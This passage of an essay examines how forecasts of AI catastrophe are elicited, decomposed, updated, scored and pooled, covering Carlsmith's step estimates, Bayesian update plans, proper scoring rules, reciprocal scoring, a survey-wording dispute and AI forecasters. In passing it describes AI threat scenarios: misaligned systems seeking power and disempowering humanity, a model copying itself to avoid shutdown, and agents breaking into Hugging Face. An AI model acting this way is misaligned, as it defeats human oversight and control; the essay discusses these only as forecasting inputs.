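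The follow-up doesn't establish that the public's real estimate is 1 in 30 million. It changed both the form of the answer and the examples people saw, so we can't tell which change mattered. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people gave AI extinction the lowest probability on the new list. Karger suggests that they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk is very low.

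The low figure, 1 in 15 million, is also hard to believe if taken literally. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives it roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 77-year period. Humanity would have to be more than a thousand times less likely to die out than that, despite having nuclear weapons.

Percentages have the opposite problem. Few everyday events have a chance of 1 in 100,000, and someone who thinks in whole percentages has almost no options between "impossible" and 1%. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

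Examples can improve an estimate when the right answer is known. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger stressed that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average.

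He also described early results from a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, which then had data from only a few hundred people. Some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate answers than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 account of the tournament's resolved questions still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* cited the 750,000-fold difference in criticizing the institute's newer panel, and one of the panel's researchers replied that the panel includes its own tests of framing.

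Specialists and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the format, since many had firm views beforehand and superforecasters use probabilities regularly. The institute had not tested this by the time of Karger's interview. Even a tenth of the public's shift in log-odds would change the odds by a factor of nearly four, which is a large part of the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

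Question framing affects experts' forecasts too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, sometimes gave a year and asked for a probability, and sometimes gave a probability and asked for a year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they produced different forecasts on every prediction question. The survey's organisers averaged the two, which is reasonable but doesn't show which answer was nearer the truth.

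Asking forecasters for frequencies instead of probabilities has problems too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that Dutch cancer specialists disliked marking probabilities on a bare line from 0 to 1, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. The researchers then asked them to imagine a hundred patients with particular features. Oesophageal cancer is so rare in the Netherlands that the specialists found this very hard, and in some cases impossible. AI forecasters would find it even harder to imagine a hundred worlds that build superintelligent AI.

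Researchers need to deal with these effects before they can measure motives. Giving everyone the same question is not enough, because a format may affect some people more than others. Suppose an engineer who thinks catastrophe very unlikely writes 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on another, while a worried colleague writes 20% on the first and 1 in 5 on the second. Neither has changed their mind, but their estimates are 3.2 apart in log-odds on the first form and 14.7 apart on the second. If employers shifted estimates by 0.3, as taking sides did for the debaters, a researcher could easily miss the effect or mistake a difference in how people use small numbers for a difference in loyalty.

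A better survey would randomly assign the two formats within each group of experts and ask about some rare events with known frequencies. Someone who puts the risk of death from stings at 1 in 1,000 has overestimated it fiftyfold, so their 2% estimate for AI is somewhat suspect. But dividing the 2% by fifty would be rash, since they may have thought much harder about AI than about stings.

### Splitting a forecast into steps

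A forecaster can also break a catastrophe into events that would all have to happen, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. This makes it harder to answer from a general feeling about AI, and it shows other people where they disagree with the forecaster. Joe Carlsmith reached his original 5% estimate in six steps, estimating the probability of each on the assumption that the previous ones had happened.

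| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI agents that are capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
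| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for each step multiply to about 5%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that reviewers who used the same steps reached different totals. But splitting the forecast into steps can show whether two people disagree about the incentives to build the relevant AI systems or about how easily people could stop them. It also helped Carlsmith see that his total was too low.

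Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can push an estimate down for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Many people hesitate to call anything 98% likely. If a catastrophe requires ten steps and the evidence supports 98% for each, the total probability is 82%. A forecaster who cautiously writes 90% for each step gets 35%. Adding more steps would lower the total further, even if each one were nearly certain.

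Another error is to forget that the steps are connected. Suppose four steps each look 50% likely when considered alone, but each of the last three is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened. A world in which AI has already escaped one safeguard is probably a world with weak safeguards. The correct total is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 26%

Multiplying 50% four times gives only 6%.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. If one route has a 5% chance and two independent routes have a 3% chance each, the chance of at least one is

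1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 10.6%

A forecaster who analysed only the first route and called the result p(doom) would underestimate it by half. People are bad at noticing such gaps. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed major branches, people, including car mechanics, raised their estimate for "all other problems" far less than they should have.

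The same study found that people judged a cause more important when the diagram presented it as two separate causes. Listing many routes to catastrophe can therefore inflate an estimate. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes and gives each 2% because that feels small. The total is 18%, but if the evidence supported only 0.2% for each, it should have been 2%. A pessimist who lists every way to fail and an optimist who lists every condition for failure can both calculate correctly and reach very different estimates.

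Karvetski and colleagues looked for splitting a question into parts in tournament forecasters' explanations, but found it in fewer than 1% of them, too few to test whether it improves accuracy. A cautious forecaster would also make a direct estimate, include an estimate for routes to catastrophe not on the list, and try the calculation both as a chain of failures that leads to catastrophe and as a chain of things that must go right to avoid it. If the answers differ widely, the forecast needs more thought, because none of these methods should be trusted automatically.

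### Writing down how to update

A forecaster can commit in advance to how a future event would change their estimate. Suppose an expert puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%. She chooses a warning sign, such as a respected testing group finding by a certain date that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She thinks the sign has a 60% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The total chance of seeing it is

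0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22%

By Bayes' rule, her estimate after seeing the sign should be

(0.05 × 0.60) / 0.22 = 13.6%

If the date passes without the sign, it should be

(0.05 × 0.40) / 0.78 = 2.6%

The two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average 5%:

0.22 × 13.6% + 0.78 × 2.6% = 5%

A forecaster who revises her estimate in only one direction breaks this rule. If she would rise to 13.6% after the sign but stay at 5% without it, her expected future estimate is 6.9%, so she has no good reason to say 5% today. If she would fall to 2.6% without the sign but explain it away and stay at 5% if it appeared, her expected future estimate is 3.1%. Dread or a reputation for warning might produce the first pattern, and hope might produce the second.

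The error grows with repetition. The next table assumes ten independent signs of this kind and a starting estimate of 5%. On average, two of the ten would appear if no catastrophe were coming, and six would appear if one were.

| Signs that appear | Updates both ways | Only ever raises the estimate | Only ever lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.2% | 32% | 0.02% |
| 6 of 10 | 71% | 97% | 0.3% |

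A forecaster who revises the estimate in only one direction becomes much more worried even when the evidence is reassuring, or calmer even as warnings accumulate. The forecaster could defend every revision, and without a written plan nobody could identify the revisions that the forecaster failed to make. The belief-movement test needs dozens of forecasts to reveal a problem, but a plan lets others check one person after one event.

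Barely changing a forecast after good news is not always a mistake. Karger says sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave about a 1% chance that testers would find such dangerous abilities by 2030. If that happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. For these numbers to be consistent, their estimate should fall only to 0.091% if it didn't happen. They already expected the good news, so it gives them little reason to change their estimate. A worried forecaster who had thought the finding likely would need to lower theirs much further.

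A good plan for updating a forecast needs specific, informative signs to watch for. To find such signs, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. They asked each expert to build a simple network of events that would change the expert's view of AI risk, and turned the results into 75 forecasting questions. A forecaster could pick several events from such a list and write down how likely catastrophe would be if each one happened and if it did not. Including signs that an opponent finds important would also make it harder to pick only comforting ones.

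A forecaster who plans in advance which signs would change their estimate may still miss some. Few forecasters, for example, are likely to have written down beforehand the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It can also be unclear whether an event that nearly matches a listed sign counts. New details can justify departing from the plan, such as the discovery that testers had disabled the model's normal safeguards. A forecaster who departs from the plan should say why, and their exceptions across several signs should not all favour the same conclusion.

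A plan for updating on evidence also doesn't correct the starting estimate, and a motive can affect the probabilities in the plan. Someone who doesn't want to change their mind can give every sign a 21% chance if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, so seeing one sign would move an estimate of 5% only to 5.2%. Other people can then ask, before anything has happened, what evidence would persuade that forecaster.

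## Scoring, panels and the pooling of forecasts

Organisations that collect forecasts can pay people for accuracy and combine the answers of people who disagree. Either could reduce the effect of forecasters' motives, but a badly designed payment or an unbalanced panel can also add a bias that none of the forecasters had.

### Paying for a forecast that nobody can check

Tournament organisers usually pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. Two examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better on both.

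The table compares two forecasters when the evidence supports a 5% chance of disaster. One reports 5% and the other reports 0.5%.

| | Brier, says 5% | Brier, says 0.5% | Logarithmic, says 5% | Logarithmic, says 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Disaster | 1.81 | 1.98 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Expected score | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.199 | 0.270 |

Saying 0.5% when the evidence supports 5% understates the risk tenfold but worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 2 (or 0.002 on the common version that runs from 0 to 1). Saying 45.5% when the evidence supports 50% worsens it by the same amount, because the expected loss depends only on the gap in percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the tenfold understatement is 0.071, about 17 times the penalty for saying 45.5% instead of 50%.

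The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to rare disasters, but it still needs a lot of data. The two forecasters would have to answer about 207 independent questions like this one before the accurate forecaster's lead reached twice its standard error, compared with about 375 under the Brier score. Someone who says 0% also gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens, so organisers often set a lowest permitted answer, but a floor of 1% would give forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% the same score.

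Neither rule works for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Forecasters can collect only if there is no disaster, and in that row of the table a forecast of zero scores best, whatever they believe. Even a guaranteed payment in 2100 would come too late to motivate most of them. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) concludes that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, and proposes that organisers also score forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgments.

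### Predicting one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance from that median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

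Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. If the others know that at least one of the three always does careful work, 500 million is the only stable answer, provided that careful work leads everyone to the same number. Careful work has not produced that agreement on AI catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, two groups that had spent weeks on the question still gave median probabilities of 20% and 0.12%.

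In a formal model, Karger and colleagues suppose that a forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others. If x is her own best estimate and m is the answer she expects from the other team, she should report

f = (αx + πm) / (α + π)

where α is the weight she puts on the truth and π the weight of the prize. The model assumes that nobody's information is biased, so she has no reason to expect others to differ from her, and x and m are equal. But a worried forecaster might believe 10% and expect the other team to say 1%. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she should report 2.8%. A calm forecaster who faces a worried team has the same reason to report too high a number. If both teams share a bias, nobody loses any money by it.

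In the main experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about a month ahead. One group could win money for good Brier scores, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the matching group was as accurate as the Brier group and more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that participants thought possible, the matching group did slightly worse than the Brier group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment was closer to a different method, in which organisers score people against a trusted stand-in for the truth. The experiment also used questions where recent data gave everyone a similar starting point.

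A second study was closer to the real use. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but their pooled forecasts underestimated total deaths. The pooled median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, against almost 379,000 reported, and about 110,000 for 2021, against almost 317,000 reported by the end of September alone. Independent teams can agree and still be wrong in the same direction. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

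The 2022 tournament on existential risk also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. I would not treat this as evidence that the low numbers are better. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusual estimate will predict others badly, even if the estimate is right. The gap could therefore appear even if the least worried people understood their opponents' arguments no better than the others did.

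### The truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a way to pay people for minority opinions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out commoner than the group predicted earn points, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

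A panel might be asked whether the risk of AI catastrophe is above 5%. If members predict that 20% will say yes and 30% do, each yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and each no scores −0.13, so the minority answer scores higher.

Honest answers score well because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the risk is above 5% knows that at least one person holds that view, so she should expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts. Prelec showed that truthful answers then maximise the expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority.

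The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. Stereotypes can undermine those shared assumptions. If the panel thinks of AI researchers as alarmists, it might predict that 60% will say yes when only 45% do. Each yes would then score −0.29 and each no +0.32. A member who had noticed the stereotype could raise her score by saying no regardless of what she believed. If the panel instead thought of researchers as complacent, she could raise it by saying yes.

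Even when the method works, it rewards sincerity rather than accuracy. People misled by hope or dread believe their own answers, so they would score well by reporting them. The method could help test Coxon's claim about senior staff, but it could not show whether their fear is justified.

### Questions that come due sooner

Organisers can also pay for accuracy on questions that bear on catastrophe but will be resolved within a few years, though such questions are hard to find. McCaslin and colleagues rated the questions from their expert interviews by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They expressed it as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether AI causes extinction.

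*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, illustrates a score of roughly 5% to 10% with a worried person whose estimate of the risk is 25% and who gives a certain event a 20% chance. If the event happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, their estimate rises to 29.7%. Most questions score far lower. Among those that McCaslin and colleagues compared, the best scored 6.3% and asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. Another, which scored 3.6%, asked whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

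These scores came from only eight superforecasters, who made some of their judgments in under a minute. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. Sceptical raters could therefore discard a question that would greatly change worried experts' forecasts, and worried raters could do the reverse. The interviewees could win $1,000 for proposing one of the most valuable questions. If people competing for such a prize know who the raters are, they have a reason to propose questions those raters already find convincing.

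The method also takes a lot of work. A good record on near-term questions supports a forecast of extinction only if the forecaster is right about how the near-term events bear on extinction. A forecaster could correctly predict that AI will freeze people's bank accounts and still be wrong about what that implies for human survival.

### The dispute over the expert panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A predicted share is not a probability. For example, a person can expect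 a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, used examples to show how far the two can differ. In an adapted version, an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

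0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

That is her best answer because the institute scores squared errors. If it scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely. With squared errors and the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance.

The difference affects estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The panel later put that risk at 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, that scenario contributes 2.3 percentage points to the overall risk, but with a 4% chance it contributes 0.4.

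The institute asked about the panel's votes so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone will be able to count the votes. Ezra Karger added that a stubborn expert who will always say "rapid" can still give useful information by predicting what others will say. titotal replied that one answer cannot separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. An expert who thinks that colleagues fall for hype would predict many votes for "rapid" while expecting slow progress.

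By 2 December the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose "rapid". The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell how many people answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. titotal accepted that the error affected only one of 18 questions and did not undermine the rest of the report. titotal also suggested that the institute ask for the probability directly, alongside a question it could score.

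### What an adversarial collaboration can achieve

An adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, takes a lot of time. If the median hours in the 2023 project were typical, its participants spent about 1,200 hours on it in total, not counting the time of the staff who ran it.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Forecasts of AI's economic effects, which attract much public argument, mattered little to either side's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

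The project also helps explain why more discussion may not bring agreement. The questions most informative to the worried participants were mostly about alignment research, while those most informative to the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power. Settling a question that matters to one side would often do little to change the other side's view. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if any single question could resolve a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

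They also say that something other than argument may sustain the beliefs, and cite Kunda's review of motivated reasoning. The format itself might contribute, because participants joined as members of a "concerned" or "sceptic" group, and taking a side was enough to bias the debaters. A future project could test this by telling only some participants which group they belong to.

### Pooling and the choice of panel

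A government that needs one number could average the two sides. If half of a panel says 20% and half says 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%. Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds. The odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, so the pooled odds are

√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

which is a probability of about 1.7%. The two methods use the same forecasts, yet their results differ by a factor of about 6.5 in odds.

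A reader who thinks one side is right, and gives each an even chance, should use the arithmetic mean, 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both sides read the same evidence and differ because of errors that push their log-odds up or down.

The make-up of the panel matters as much as the formula.

| Share of panel saying 20% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
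| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | Anywhere from 0.12% to 20% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |

An organiser who reports the median can therefore move the result from 0.12% to 20% by inviting more people from one side, without changing anyone's mind.

Opposite biases can cancel in a large group, but only under narrow conditions. If the evidence supports 2%, fear that doubles a person's odds produces an estimate of 3.9%, and hope that halves them produces 1.0%. With equal numbers of fearful and hopeful panelists, the geometric mean of the odds gives exactly 2%, while the arithmetic mean is 2.5%. If three-quarters of the panel are fearful, even the geometric mean rises to 2.8%. A bias that everyone shares does not cancel, however large the panel. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million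 resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

Past accuracy, the natural basis for giving some members more weight, offers little help here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall. An organiser can at least choose the mix of members before seeing any forecasts and publish each group's results beside the pooled figure so that readers can apply their own weights.

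### Anonymity and disclosure

Forecasters who answer anonymously don't have to worry about what their employer or friends will think. In reciprocal scoring, hiding who belongs to which team also makes it harder for friends to agree on their answers and split the prize. But people think more carefully when they expect to justify a judgment, and readers cannot check an unidentified forecaster for conflicts of interest. Organisers can get most of the benefits of both anonymity and accountability by withholding names from the public while collecting written reasons and recording each forecaster's employer, shareholdings and grants.

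Telling readers about a conflict of interest can leave them more misled. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when the person they advised guessed high suggested about $20 when the conflict was kept secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have felt that disclosure freed them to exaggerate, or may have raised their figures because they expected people to discount them.

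An AI expert who says "I own shares in OpenAI" poses a further problem. Listeners can't tell which way to correct the expert's forecast, because owning shares can motivate either alarm or calm. Disclosure is more useful to someone with many forecasts, who can compare those from people with and without shares. It would probably also do less harm if organisers collected the information privately and published it by group, because advisers would then not be warning listeners and expecting them to discount the advice.

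### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary short-term events about as well as the best humans. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still led the best model on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the model 0.101, where lower is better. The report projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms.

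A separate contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, had a similar result with new human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals in the 2026 contest still beat every individual AI system.

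Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that the 2024 comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also notes that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price it received. Copying a price works well for elections and interest rates, but AI catastrophe has no trustworthy price to copy, because traders could not collect their winnings if humanity went extinct.

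Skill on short-term questions may not extend to questions about AI catastrophe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on such questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

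An AI forecaster could inherit bias from its training, even though it has no career or finances to protect. It learns from text that worried and sceptical people wrote, and the developer that trains it further has a commercial interest in how it talks about AI. The language models in Kauk's study put existential risk from AI at 10%, close to what researchers had said in 2023. They may have weighed the arguments independently or repeated a number that appears often in their training text. Pooling many models would not remove an error that they share. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the best ten did.

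Researchers could give thousands of copies of a model the same file of evidence, tell half that they work for an AI company and half that they work for a safety charity, and compare the estimates. This experiment would be easy with AI systems but almost impossible with human experts. Researchers could also ask models from rival developers about the danger from each developer's products. If a model rated its own developer's systems as safer than rivals' models did, that would suggest a bias like an employee's, although the model might also have more information about those systems.
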